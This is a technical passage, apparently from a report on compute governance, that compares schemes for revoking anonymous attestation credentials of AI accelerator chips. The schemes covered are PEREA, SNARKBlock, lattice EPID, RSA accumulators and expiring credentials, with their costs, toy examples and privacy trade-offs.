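A manager could also shorten the list by deleting old entries, but the chips removed from it would pass the check again. This is harmless only once a chip is too old to matter.

PEREA, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2008, limits the work differently, by checking only a user's most recent sessions, say the last 30. Each user has a credential containing a queue of tickets from those sessions. To start a new session, the user proves in zero knowledge that none of these tickets is on the blocklist. An accumulator of the blocklist keeps the proof for each ticket the same size however long the list is. The server then signs an updated queue, with the new ticket added and the oldest removed.

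The server's work now depends on the length of the queue instead of the length of the list. When the list changes, the user still has to update the data needed for the proofs. A blocked user stays blocked as long as the entry remains, because only new sessions can push the listed ticket out of the queue.

Under PEREA, the regulator cannot punish old misbehaviour. If a chip reports once a day and its queue has 30 tickets, the regulator has 30 days to identify a bad report and list its ticket. After that, the ticket has left the queue and listing it has no effect. This could be too short for smuggling cases, in which evidence may take months to emerge. A queue of 365 tickets would give the regulator a year, but each report would require about twelve times as much computation. A chip that attested 1,000 times a day would need 30,000 tickets to cover one month. PEREA therefore suits infrequent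 reports much better than attestation at every connection.

### Reusing proofs on long lists

An EPID chip starts its proofs from scratch for every signature, even though most of a long revocation list stays the same from one day to the next. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) shows how to reuse work from earlier proofs without making the signatures linkable. The system was designed for moderating websites, where the blocklist contains tags from abusive posts.

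SNARKBlock uses zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check even when the statement is very long. Producing them is slow, however. One proof covering two million entries would need about 4 terabytes of memory and take three hours on a cluster with 256 cores. SNARKBlock therefore divides the work:

1. The user splits the blocklist into chunks of, for example, 1,024 or 8,192 entries.
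2. For each chunk, the user produces a proof that their secret key made none of its tags, and stores this proof.
3. For each new post, the user combines all the stored proofs into a single short one. It shows that every chunk proof is valid and that all of them concern the same secret key, without revealing the key or the chunk proofs.
4. When the list grows, the user makes new proofs only for the chunks that have changed.

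The third step hides the chunk proofs with fresh random numbers for each post, so nobody can tell that two posts rely on the same proofs. It also stops a blocked user from borrowing a friend's key for the chunk that contains the blocked user's tag. The most recent entries go into a buffer of much smaller chunks so that new bans don't cause long delays.

SNARKBlock gives the verifier much less data to receive and much less computation to do. For a list of four million entries, a SNARKBlock proof is 130 kilobytes, compared with about 575 megabytes for BLAC. For 134 million entries, it is still below 200 kilobytes. With a list of nearly 17 million entries, a server can check at least 35 proofs per second. At the speeds assumed above, checking a single unbatched EPID signature against the same list would take almost an hour.

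The user's side is slower. In the tests, a desktop computer with eight cores and 64 gigabytes of memory took up to 200 seconds to process 12,000 new entries. At that rate, a new chip facing a list of 450,000 entries would have to compute for about two hours before its first report. Combining the stored proofs also adds time to each report, and Rosenberg and colleagues consider the system impractical for live chat when the list is long. An AI chip that reports once a day could easily accommodate that delay.

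The secret key is a bigger obstacle for AI chips. Computing the chunk proofs requires the key, and a small security module could hardly do calculations of this size. The server that hosts the chip has enough computing power, but giving it the key would let the owner copy the key. The calculation would have to run in a larger protected area that could withstand attacks by the owner.

SNARKBlock also requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters and then destroys the secret numbers behind them. Anyone who kept these numbers could forge proofs for revoked chips, but could not use them to identify honest chips. Several parties can generate the parameters together, and the setup is then safe if at least one of them is honest. SNARKBlock's tags are hashes of the key and a random number, so a list of existing EPID tags would not work without redesigning the proofs.

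According to *ShadowBlock* (2025), which proposes a newer scheme, SNARKBlock also has a weakness with deletions: removing even one entry from its list forces all remaining users to regenerate their proofs. In SNARKBlock's own design, every user has to redo only the proof for the chunk that contained the entry. EPID would need such a deletion each time a manager moved a chip to the private-key list.

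*zk-promises*, a framework presented in 2025, replaces the search through a list with a change to the user's own credential. With each post, the user gives the service a "callback", which the service can later use to ban the user or lower their reputation score. Bans can be temporary. Zero-knowledge proofs ensure that the user updates the credential according to the rules, and proving one's reputation takes less than a second. An AI chip using this approach would have to store and update a credential as well as protect a fixed key.

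### Schemes that resist quantum computers

Researchers have proposed EPID schemes that would withstand attacks by a large quantum computer, but the signatures these produce are much bigger than elliptic-curve ones, even with short revocation lists.

El Kassem and colleagues built and timed the first EPID scheme based on lattices. With 1,000 revoked chips, a signature is 854 megabytes, and a desktop processor takes more than six minutes to produce it and two minutes to check it. Nearly all of the size comes from proving that the chip belongs to the group, so a signature is 836 megabytes even when the list is empty. Each revoked chip adds only 18 kilobytes and about 13 milliseconds of signing time.

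Other designs use only hash functions and ciphers. Jeudy and Sanders review a 2019 scheme of this kind with signatures of about 217 megabytes for a group of a billion chips. A variant reduces this to 5 megabytes, but every chip has to enrol again whenever a new one joins. A hash-based scheme from 2024 has signatures of about 11.8 megabytes for 1,000 entries, which take close to 90 seconds to generate.

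Jeudy and Sanders's own lattice scheme is smaller still:

| Scheme | Fixed part of the signature | Added per entry | Total with 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Kassem and colleagues | 836 MB | 18 KB | 854 MB |
| Hash-based scheme of 2024 | about 1 MB | about 11 KB | 11.8 MB |
| Jeudy and Sanders | 118 KB | 5.3 KB | 5.3 MB |

Jeudy and Sanders's signature is about 170 kilobytes with ten entries on the revocation list. They describe their scheme as around 160 times more compact than the earlier lattice scheme, which is true of the whole signature at 1,000 entries. But most of that gain comes from a better proof of membership, and the size each additional revoked chip adds to the signature has fallen only by a factor of about three and a half.

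### Moving the work out of the zero-knowledge proof

Lattice tags have the form a·s + e, where s is the chip's secret, a is public and e is a small error. Without the error, anyone could find s by dividing the tag by a. In the scheme by El Kassem and colleagues, the chip disguises every entry on the revocation list with secret random values and must then prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly, so the proof gets longer with every entry.

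Jeudy and Sanders make the disguise public and leave most of the calculation to the verifier:

1. For each listed tag, the chip and the verifier use a hash function to derive the same small multiplier γ. They multiply both a and the tag by it.
2. The chip generates a fresh key pair for Falcon, a lattice-based signature scheme. The public key is h. The private key is a trapdoor that lets the chip find a small x for which x·h is close to any chosen target.
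3. The chip publishes t = h·s + e′, where e′ is another small error, and proves in zero knowledge that t contains its certified secret.
4. For each entry, the chip uses the trapdoor to find a small x for which x·h is close to γ·a. It sends x openly, and the verifier can check it without a zero-knowledge proof.
5. The verifier computes x·t, which is close to γ·a·s, and compares it with γ times the listed tag. If the two are close, the same secret made both, and the chip is revoked.

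Ordinary numbers modulo 1,009 can illustrate the comparison. Suppose chip X, with s = 3, made the listed tag with a = 400 and an error of 1. The tag is 400·3 + 1 = 1,201, which is 192 modulo 1,009. With γ = 2, the target γ·a is 800 and the disguised tag is 384. If h = 114, then x = 7 works, because 7·114 = 798. The verifier gets these results:

| | t = 114·s + 1 | 7·t modulo 1,009 | Distance from 384 | Result |
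|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip X (s = 3) | 343 | 383 | 1 | Revoked |
| Chip Y (s = 5) | 571 | 970 | 423 | Passes |

(The distance for chip Y is 423 because the numbers start again after 1,008.) In the real scheme, each of these numbers is a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients, and finding a small x without the trapdoor is infeasible.

The zero-knowledge proof now covers t and a few other values, regardless of the length of the list. It takes up about 73 kilobytes. The series of x values grows with the list, but it compresses well because the values are small.

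Jeudy and Sanders have not yet implemented the scheme, so its speed is unknown. They expect it to be faster than the hash-based schemes, because the non-revocation part requires only one Falcon key and one Falcon signature per entry. But the scheme needs much larger numbers than standard Falcon to keep unrevoked chips from failing the comparison by accident, so published Falcon speeds would overstate its speed.

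Research on these schemes is moving quickly. Jeudy and Sanders posted their scheme in July 2025 and presented it at Eurocrypt 2026. In between, Chen, He and colleagues proposed building EPID from group actions, a different kind of mathematics that also underlies some other post-quantum schemes (*A Framework for Efficient Enhanced Privacy ID from Group Actions*, 2025).

Jeudy and Sanders's signature sizes are already practical for a short list of extracted keys, since a data centre could easily handle a daily report of 170 kilobytes. But each entry is about forty times as large as an unbatched entry on an elliptic curve. With 100,000 entries, a signature is 533 megabytes, and at the same rate a list of 450,000 smuggled chips would make every report about 2.4 gigabytes.

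## Proving that a chip is on a list of valid chips

A signature revocation list slows every chip down as it grows. Chips can avoid this by proving instead that they are on a list of valid chips. The issuer condenses that list into one number, called an accumulator, and each chip proves in zero knowledge that it belongs to the accumulated set. The proof is the same size whether the issuer has removed ten chips or 450,000. *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) introduced the first accumulator that allows members to be removed efficiently. It was designed for group signatures and anonymous credentials, and most later work is about digital identity documents rather than chips.

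### One number for the whole set

The issuer picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and a starting number g. At enrolment, each chip gets a prime of its own, separate from its member secret f, and the issuer includes this prime in the chip's certificate. The set value v is g raised to the product of all the members' primes:

v = g^(e₁ · e₂ · e₃ · …) modulo n

A chip with the prime e also holds a witness w, which is g raised to the product of the primes of all the other chips on the list. Raising w to the power e multiplies that product by the missing prime, so w^e = v.

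For a toy example, let p = 11, q = 23, n = 253 and g = 4. Chips X, Y and Z have the primes 3, 7 and 13, whose product is 273, so v = 4^273 mod 253 = 174. Y's witness is 4^(3·13) mod 253 = 25, and 25^7 mod 253 = 174, which matches v.

### Removing a chip

Suppose the issuer wants to remove chip X, whose prime is d = 3:

1. The issuer computes v′ = v^(1/d), the d-th root of v modulo n, and publishes v′ and d.
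2. Each remaining chip finds whole numbers a and b for which a·e + b·d = 1. Euclid's algorithm finds them quickly for any two different primes.
3. The chip replaces its witness with w′ = w^b · v′^a.

Only the issuer can take the root, because this requires p and q. It finds that 147 is the inverse of 3 modulo (p−1)(q−1) = 220, since 3 · 147 = 441 = 2 · 220 + 1, and computes v′ = 174^147 = 202. Chip Y uses a = 1 and b = −2, because 1 · 7 − 2 · 3 = 1, and gets w′ = 25^(−2) · 202 = 108.

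| | Prime | Witness for v = 174 | Witness for v′ = 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip X | 3 | 202 | none |
| Chip Y | 7 | 25 | 108 |
| Chip Z | 13 | 213 | 192 |

The new witness works because w^e = v and v = v′^d:

w′^e = w^(e·b) · v′^(e·a) = v^b · v′^(a·e) = v′^(b·d + a·e) = v′

Chip X can't follow the same steps because it would need integers a and b with a·3 + b·3 = 1, and the left side is always a multiple of 3. It would instead have to find a number u with u^3 = v′ = 4^91 some other way. If it could, it would also have a cube root of g, because (u · 4^(−30))^3 = 4^(91−90) = 4. In the toy example, anyone can factor 253 and take the root. For a large n, the strong RSA assumption is that nobody without p and q can feasibly find any root of a random number. Under this assumption, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya prove that removed members cannot prove membership again, even if they pool what they know.

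### The proof in a report

Showing e or w to a verifier would identify the chip. The chip therefore blinds its witness as W = w · h^r, where h is a public number and r is random, so that W^e = v · h^(r·e). It proves in zero knowledge that it knows values satisfying this equation and that the same e is in its certificate. The link to the certificate is essential because, in the basic scheme, anyone can compute any member's witness from the issuer's public archive of primes.

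Camenisch and Lysyanskaya estimate that this takes about twice as much work as an anonymous proof of membership without revocation. *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* reports that a more recent design based on pairings produces a 304-byte proof, which takes 3 milliseconds to generate on a smartphone and about 5 to verify. With 450,000 revoked chips, unbatched EPID proofs would add 58 megabytes to each signature.

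### Every removal reaches every chip

These short proofs require chips to do extra work between signatures. Each removal changes the set value and makes all existing witnesses out of date, so a chip must update its witness before it can sign against the new value. To do this, it has to download the primes removed since its last update. It can multiply them together and process them in one step, but the exponent a is then about as long as the whole product, so the work still grows with the number of removals.

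If each prime takes up 32 bytes and raising a number to such a power takes half a millisecond, catching up on 1,000 removals requires 32 kilobytes of data and half a second of computation, and catching up on 450,000 requires about 14 megabytes and nearly four minutes. A chip does this work once per removal, whereas it has to repeat EPID's proofs for every signature. The update doesn't use the member secret f, so the server that hosts the chip can do it without being trusted with the key.

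The issuer can add a new chip without changing v by giving the chip the e-th root of the current v as its witness. A manufacturer could enrol millions of chips this way, and existing chips would need to update their witnesses only when a chip is removed.

Researchers wanted a short update that would cover any number of removals at once, and a 2007 scheme by Wang and colleagues seemed to provide one. Camacho and Hevia broke it in *On the Impossibility of Batch Update for Cryptographic Accumulators* (2010) with a simple attack in which a removed member applies the published update to its old witness and gets a valid new one.

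They also proved that no repair is possible, using a counting argument. Imagine someone who holds the witnesses of all N members. The issuer removes m of them and publishes an update. This person tries the update on every witness, and the ones that fail must belong to the removed members. The update, together with the new set value, therefore contains enough information to reconstruct the list of removed members, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest description of that list. This takes at least

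m · log₂(N/m) bits

For 450,000 removals among ten million chips, the minimum update is about 250 kilobytes. That is much less than the 14 megabytes above, so better schemes are possible, but the update's size will always depend on the number of removals. The proof assumes that updating and checking a witness are deterministic, though Camacho and Hevia believe it can be extended.

The issuer also can't avoid the problem by exempting most chips from the update. Christ and Bonneau prove a general trade-off between the length of the published set value and how often members' proofs must change. Abusalah, Anthoine and colleagues (2025) found in *Lower Bounding Update Frequency in Short Accumulators and Vector Commitments* that adding a single member invalidates nearly all existing proofs if the set value is barely longer than the security level. RSA set values are far longer, so this limit doesn't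 rule out the additions described above, which leave existing proofs valid.

### Trees and lattices

A quantum computer could factor n and take roots as easily as the issuer. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures* (Ling, Nguyen et al., 2018) instead uses a hash tree based on lattice problems. Each chip has a leaf containing its public key. The issuer hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. The root is the set value, and a chip's witness consists of the neighbouring hashes along the path from its leaf to the root.

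To remove a chip, the issuer sets its leaf to zero and recalculates only the hashes on the path from that leaf to the root. A tree for ten million chips has 24 levels, so each removal changes 24 hashes. The issuer publishes a new root each period. When a chip signs, it proves in zero knowledge that it has a path from a nonzero leaf to this root.

Verifiers download only the new root. A signer downloads its own path, which has 24 hashes no matter how many chips the issuer has removed. Camacho and Hevia's limit doesn't apply here because it covers a single update that serves everybody, and in this scheme each chip gets different data. Ling and colleagues don't consider their scheme truly practical yet, and it lets an authority identify any signer.

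Later lattice designs are closer to the RSA accumulator. In *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025), a member updates its witness after each change by adding one published vector. *Lattice-Based Accumulator and Application to Anonymous Credential Revocation* (Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen, 2025) combines a new accumulator with an existing post-quantum credential system.

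Trees are already fast enough with ordinary hash functions and elliptic-curve proofs, although these proofs would not resist a quantum computer. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) puts revoked credentials in the tree, and a holder proves that its own position is empty or contains someone else's entry. On a desktop computer, a proof took 0.37 seconds to generate and 4 milliseconds to check. Using a tree with five levels instead of 50 raised the proving time to 2.1 seconds, because the shorter tree replaces hashing with a more complicated method.

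### Removal by serial number

To remove a chip from the list, the issuer has to know its prime. If the issuer recorded the prime with the chip's serial number at enrolment, it can remove the chip using a serial number from an invoice, without the chip's key or a signature from it. The method therefore works on a diverted chip whose key has not been extracted. It also works on a compromised chip if the issuer learns which chip the key came from. A complete leaked key would reveal this because the certificate contains the prime.

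The issuer can't use the list of primes to trace signatures in secret, as it could with a store of revocation tokens. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's security argument holds even though the primes of all current and past members are public, so the signatures a chip made before its removal remain anonymous and unlinkable. *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge* (Correia, Correia and Rodrigues, 2023) warns that accumulators may make a revoked user's past actions linkable, which can happen in particular designs but doesn't follow from removing a prime.

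ShadowPath gives weaker protection, because an issuer that cooperates with a verifier could trace every credential. Each proof comes with a value computed from the credential's hidden identifier and a random number that the verifier also receives. Anyone who knows both can recompute this value, and the issuer learns the identifier at enrolment.

A verifier that catches a chip cheating can't remove it from the accumulator on its own. As Jeudy and Sanders point out, removal requires the chip's identifier, and the verifier has only an anonymous signature, so an authority would have to open the signature first. A signature revocation list, by contrast, needs only the tag from the bad report. It can also exclude a chip by its serial number if the manager recorded a tag from that chip at enrolment.

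An issuer that cooperates with a verifier can test whether a machine contains a particular chip by removing that chip from the list and seeing whether the machine stops passing. *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* considers this attack unavoidable, but notes that it leaves a public record because the set values are public. An auditor could ask why the issuer removed a chip and then restored it. To avoid leaving a record, the issuer could send the false removal only to that machine. Chips would therefore need a way to check that everyone has received the same set value, a problem that Herbke and colleagues leave outside their security model.

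### What an update request gives away

In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme, every chip reads the same public archive, so a chip doesn't have to include its prime when it requests an update. The request still comes from an internet address, and the amount of data requested shows how long ago the chip last updated. If a chip updates immediately before it signs, someone who observes both events may be able to match them by timing.

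Getting help from the issuer is faster than updating alone, but the chip would have to identify itself. The issuer could then compute a new witness with a single exponentiation or send a new path through the tree. ALLOSAUR, a scheme for digital identity wallets, addresses this problem by using several servers. The holder splits its identifier into shares and sends one to each server. The servers calculate with the shares, and the holder combines their answers into an updated witness. No single server learns the identifier, though the servers still see the holder's address and the time of its last update. Such help matters most for slow devices. *A Practical Implementation of ALLOSAUR Revocation That Might Be Privacy Preserving* says that a phone working alone could need anywhere from many seconds to minutes to catch up on a long list of removals.

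Each chip could also download the whole tree and find its own path in it. This hides which path the chip needs, but for ten million chips and 32-byte hashes, the leaves alone take up 320 megabytes.

### Chips that lose their connection

Slamanig and colleagues note that the signer and the verifier must have the same version of the set value, or even a valid member's signature fails. A valid chip that was offline when the value changed would therefore fail verification. Correia and colleagues consider it impractical for revocation to require every client to update when clients often lose their connection, as vehicles do.

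AI chips in a data centre are easier to keep up to date. A chip must contact the verifier anyway to deliver its report, and the verifier could then send it the latest removals. The operator of an isolated site could bring in the public list on a drive. A chip that had fallen behind would be excluded only until it caught up, but a report due within milliseconds, as in a location check, would fail if the chip hadn't updated beforehand.

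A verifier can also accept older set values. *Privacy Preserving Scalable Revocation* suggests accepting values up to 24 hours old for critical uses and up to a week old for others. But a removed chip can keep using its old witness for that long, and a chip that proves membership against an old value reveals that it belongs to the smaller group of chips that have not updated yet.

With an accumulator, an owner who blocks updates only excludes their own chip, but if the allow-list is kept inside the chip, blocking updates lets a revoked key continue to work. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) describes an allow-list of this kind, designed by Katzenbeisser and colleagues for trusted platform modules. The module stores a version number and accepts only keys marked with that number. To revoke a key,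 the manager raises the number and marks all the other keys with the new one. If the owner keeps the module offline, its number never changes and it still accepts the revoked key.

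## Credentials that expire and must be renewed

An issuer can also exclude a chip by refusing to renew its credential. Each credential works for one period, such as a week, and a chip on the issuer's exclusion list doesn't get one for the next period. Verifiers then need no revocation list, and signatures stay the same size however many chips the issuer has excluded. But chips that haven't been excluded must keep contacting the issuer for new credentials, usually identifying themselves each time.

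### How a chip renews

The chip needs a long-term identity key in addition to its member secret f. It uses f for anonymous reports and the identity key only with the issuer, which has recorded the public half together with the chip's serial number. Renewal takes four steps:

1. The chip asks for a new credential and signs the request with its identity key.
2. The issuer looks for the chip's serial number on the exclusion list and refuses if it finds it.
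3. Otherwise, the two repeat the enrolment exchange. The chip gets a credential on f that also contains the number of the new period, and the issuer still doesn't learn f.
4. When the chip signs a report, it proves that its credential is for the current period. The verifier learns the period but not which chip signed.

All credentials must expire on the same date. If each one expired exactly a week after it was issued and the chip had to reveal the expiry time, a verifier could use that time to recognise the chip.

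The issuer can refuse to renew a chip's credential if it has the chip's serial number, for example from an invoice, even if the chip's key is still secure. An anonymous signature is not enough, because the issuer doesn't know which chip made it. The issuer could instead require EPID's non-revocation proofs at each renewal, rather than with each signature. Even with 450,000 tags on the revocation list, a fast core could easily compute the proofs once a week. But a chip identifies itself when it renews, so a failed proof links it to a listed signature. A dishonest issuer could therefore trace any report by listing its tag and waiting to see which chip fails to renew.

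### Publishing the updates

In *Solving Revocation with Efficient Update of Anonymous Credentials* (2016), Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente consider credentials that last a week, a few days or hours. They object that the issuer and user must exchange messages for each renewal, which requires bandwidth, computing power and an issuer that is always available. Issuers also prefer to keep their signing key in a secured environment, away from the internet.

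Their solution needs only one conversation, at enrolment. After that, the issuer computes each update offline and publishes it. In the notation used above for EPID, the issuer keeps the value C that the chip sent at enrolment, adds a public element h₃ for the period number t, and computes

A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″ · h₃^t)^(1/(x+γ))

The issuer publishes A, x and y″ for every chip in good standing. Only the chip itself can sign with these values, because signing also requires its secrets. The issuer has to choose a new x for each update. If x stayed the same, a chip could compute a valid credential for the next period by itself, by dividing its latest A by the previous one and multiplying the latest A by the result.

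The issuer can also change the group's public key instead of a period number. Shepherd and colleagues report that Chen and Li treat regular re-keying as one of two general ways to revoke in DAA, alongside verifier-local lists. A patent, Hewlett Packard's *Revocation for direct anonymous attestation*, gives the formulas. In the pairing version, the issuer's private key is a pair (x, y), and part of its public key is X = g^x. A chip's credential includes a random element a and the value

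c = a^(x + xyf)

To re-key, the issuer picks a number β and replaces x with βx, X with X^β, and the c of every chip in good standing with c^β. In the toy group modulo 23, let a = 2, x = 2, y = 4 and f = 3. The exponent of a in c is 2 + 24 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11, so c = 2^4 = 16. With β = 3, the new c is 16^3 = 2. Recalculating c from the new x = 6 gives the same value, since the exponent is 6 + 72 = 78, which is 1 modulo 11, and 2^1 = 2.

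An excluded chip has its old c and both versions of X. To update c on its own, it would have to compute c^β without β, which is infeasible in a group of realistic size. The issuer performs one exponentiation per chip, so re-keying 5 million chips takes about eight minutes on one core.

According to the patent, the issuer can put the updated credentials on a public list, because nobody can match a DAA signature to a credential. At 48 bytes per chip, a list for 5 million chips is 240 megabytes, and one download could serve a whole data centre. This is the most private form of renewal, since the issuer learns only that somebody fetched the list.

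### How long an excluded chip keeps passing

Suppose that credentials last for a time T and that the issuer puts a chip on the exclusion list at a random moment. The chip's current credential still has T/2 left on average, and T at most. A shorter lifetime closes this gap sooner but requires more renewals, as the figures for a fleet of 5 million chips show:

| Lifetime T | Average time left | Longest time left | Renewals per second |
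|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1,389 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 58 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 8 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | 1 |

The table assumes that renewals are spread evenly and that each chip renews at the last moment. If all credentials expired together, 5 million chips would then contact the issuer at once, so they should renew at different times during, say, the last day of the period. But a chip that renews early can use its next credential even if the issuer excludes it an hour later. Renewing a time d before expiry therefore raises the average delay before an exclusion takes effect to T/2 + d and the maximum to T + d. With weekly credentials renewed a full day early, the average is 4.5 days and the maximum is 8 days.

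The issuer's computing load is small. If a renewal takes ten exponentiations, or about a millisecond, even hourly renewal would occupy fewer than two processor cores. The bigger problem with short lifetimes is that the issuer must stay online and constantly use its issuing key, which gives thieves more opportunity to steal it. Published updates avoid this exposure, but Camenisch and colleagues consider them unsuitable for periods as short as an hour, because the issuer has to recompute every credential for each update.

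One proposal combines daily credentials with an accumulator for urgent revocations. A Belgian identity card, for example, would have to process only the roughly 1,000 removals since its last renewal. Verifiers with less critical uses could ignore the accumulator and rely on the expiry date.

For diverted chips, a credential lifetime of one week is probably short enough, because months may pass before anyone notices the smuggling. A stolen key is more urgent, because a thief can use a single key to produce attestations for thousands of chips from the first day.

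### What the issuer learns

When a chip renews under its own name, the issuer learns that this chip is switched on, which internet address it uses and when it last renewed. Weekly renewals by 5 million chips would produce 260 million such records a year. The issuer could use them to compile an inventory of accelerators, which owners hope to avoid. The issuer would not learn what the chips report, to whom or how often.

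A regulator might consider these records an advantage. It could run the location check at renewal, when it knows which chip it is checking, and refuse a credential to any chip in a forbidden place. The chip's later reports would still be unlinkable, but the owner could not hide where the chip was at renewal.

As with accumulator updates, the timing of a renewal may reveal which report came from the same chip. Renewing at a random time well before the credential expires makes the renewal and the report harder to link.

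The issuer could also mark the credential itself. Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007), in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, examine an attack that Rudolph discovered, in which a DAA issuer hides identifying information in certificates so that it can identify users with a verifier's help. Each renewal gives the issuer another chance to do something similar, such as updating one chip's credential for a special public key. To prevent this, chips should check each new credential against a public key that all chips can see.

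### Processors, phones and vehicles

EPID can force a whole group to renew at once. The issuer puts the group's public key on a group revocation list, which verifiers check before the lists of individual keys and signatures. Every chip in the group then fails verification until it joins another group. Intel expects this to be rare and gives reasons such as a leaked issuing key, a critical vulnerability or a manufacturing defect. Another reason is a signature revocation list so long that it slows the group down. Honest chips can then move to a replacement group with an empty list, if the issuer can keep revoked chips out.

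Intel's SGX processors also had to renew their credentials after security updates. Anati (2016) explains in *TEE*, a set of Intel slides, that a firmware or hardware fix required the processor to register a new EPID key pair. The processor identified itself to Intel's server with a provisioning key, then enrolled through EPID's blind exchange. The credentials had no fixed lifetime because renewal was meant to show verifiers that the processor had the fix.

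Android phones regularly renew the certificates for their attestation keys. Manufacturers used to install attestation private keys in the factory. If a key leaked or a phone model turned out to have a serious flaw, Google had to revoke the key, which could cut honest owners off from many services. Under the new system, Remote Key Provisioning, each phone generates its own long-term key pair and the manufacturer uploads only the public half to Google. The phone then requests certificates for fresh attestation keys, which generally last up to two months. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) says the change was meant to let phones recover after a compromise and to stop keys from leaking in the supply chain. Android 12 made the new system optional and Android 13 made it mandatory.

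Renewal also lets Google check the phone's software. According to Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the server issues production certificates only if every stage of the boot process ran in normal mode, with verified software and debugging disabled. A phone with compromised software gets no new certificates, but it can become eligible again after an update, whereas an ordinary revocation would be permanent.

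The attestation keys in this system have ordinary certificates, so anyone can link signatures made by the same key. To protect privacy, each app gets a different key, and the phone replaces its keys regularly. Google also divides its servers so that the one that checks the phone's identity doesn't see the attestation keys. Bires concludes Google can't connect those keys to a phone. That conclusion depends on Google keeping its servers separate, whereas EPID's enrolment hides the member secret mathematically.

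Connected vehicles broadcast signed messages about their speed and position, and they change certificates often to prevent tracking. Under the European standards body ETSI's approach, authorities refuse new certificates to misbehaving vehicles and let the existing ones expire. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, call this passive revocation and say the certificates can last for weeks. They object that a malicious vehicle can keep sending false warnings until its last certificate expires, and that shorter lifetimes would greatly increase network traffic.

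*IFAL* ("Issue First Activate Later"), by Verheul, Hicks and Garcia, reduces that traffic by issuing certificates long in advance in a form the vehicle can't use until it receives an activation code. Each period, or epoch, has its own code, from which the vehicle derives the keys for that epoch's certificates. The code and its label total 28 characters, so they fit in a text message, and a mechanic could enter them during a service. Sending one day of five-minute certificates instead would take 308 text messages. An excluded vehicle gets no more codes, so it can't sign after the current epoch ends. The designers chose this approach because vehicles often have poor connections and revocation lists for hundreds of millions of vehicles would become too long.

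*ACPC* (Silva 2023) uses a tree to broadcast activation codes. Each vehicle has a leaf, and anyone who knows the value at a node can hash it to obtain all the values below. To activate every vehicle, the authority broadcasts only the top value. To exclude one vehicle out of eight, it broadcasts three values, which cover four, two and one of the others. Excluding 1,000 chips from a fleet of 5 million would take at most about 13,000 values, or 210 kilobytes at 16 bytes each. Chips wouldn't have to identify themselves to receive the broadcast. Vehicles can also request their own codes, which saves bandwidth but reveals who is asking.

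### Stolen keys

Renewal can stop a thief even if nobody has noticed the theft. If the chip picks a new secret f at each renewal, a thief who has extracted the current f and credential, but not the identity key, can use them only until the end of the period. Published updates don't offer this protection if f stays the same, because the thief can use the chip's update too.

Changing the secret f could also let a revoked chip escape by renewing, because a tag on the signature revocation list matches only the old f. The issuer therefore has to demand non-revocation proofs for the old secret before it certifies a new one. Verifiers can then delete a tag once its secret has expired, and only the issuer has to keep the full list. Silva reports a similar benefit for vehicles, whose revoked certificates don't have to stay on revocation lists as long as before.

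A thief who also has the identity key can renew in the chip's name. If the real chip keeps renewing too, the issuer receives two requests in one period and can tell that somebody has copied the key. But a thief who owns the chip can leave it switched off, so that the issuer receives only one request.

The identity key therefore needs stronger protection than the attestation key. In the later phases of Android's plan, only code in the phone's read-only memory can use the hardware key pair. That pair starts a chain of other keys, and the last key in the chain signs the requests. Intel's processors derive a new provisioning key from a secret root key after each firmware or hardware fix, as Anati describes. The derivation works in only one direction, so a thief who has an old provisioning key can't calculate the new one. Neither defence helps against an attacker who extracts the root secret.

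### Isolated sites and outages

A data centre without an internet connection can't contact the issuer, and sensitive government sites are the most likely to be offline. The issuer could give such a site a year's worth of weekly credentials in one batch, but it then couldn't exclude any of the site's chips for a year. Activation codes avoid this problem because the site stores the year's credentials in locked form, and someone brings in the latest codes on a drive each week. The operator can bring in a public list of updates the same way. If the drive arrives late, legitimate chips will fail attestation until it comes.

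An outage at the issuer can have the same effect on every customer. If chips renew at least a day before expiry, an outage of less than a day does no harm. With weekly credentials and evenly spread renewals, a full day's outage would leave about 714,000 requests waiting. A service able to renew every credential daily could clear them in four hours while also handling new requests.

For longer outages, verifiers can allow a grace period in which they accept credentials from the previous period. Excluded chips can also use their old credentials during this time, so each day added to the grace period lets them pass verification for another day. Verifiers could limit this by allowing the grace period only when they know the issuer is down.

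Commercial grace periods can last a year. When Intel discloses a flaw in its current processors, it immediately publishes new data for checking whether a machine has the fix, but verifiers don't get this data by default until 12 months later. For the flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026, Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives that date as 10 February 2027, though verifiers can ask for the new data early. Customers need time to install updates, but a year would be far too long to wait to exclude a smuggled chip.

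An out-of-date verifier can also reject legitimate devices. Android introduced a new root certificate for remotely provisioned phones, and Bayton warns that any verifier that had not added it by 10 April 2026 now rejects them. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* notes that Intel's newer attestation method reduces the need for a live connection by storing certificates locally. Somebody still has to refresh the stored copies.

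### Clocks

Expiry works only if the verifier knows the date. An attacker who sets a verifier's clock back by a month can make it accept credentials that expired weeks ago. A regulator that runs the verifier on its own servers can easily prevent this. The attack is harder to prevent when the verifier is another chip in the owner's data centre because, as Scopelliti and colleagues point out, secure hardware generally has no trusted clock. With re-keying, the verifier needs the latest public key instead of a clock, but an attacker can block delivery of that key.

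A wrong clock can also harm the signer's privacy. Verheul and colleagues assume that vehicles have roughly synchronised clocks, because an attacker who controlled a vehicle's clock could recognise the vehicle by making it sign with a certificate it had used before.

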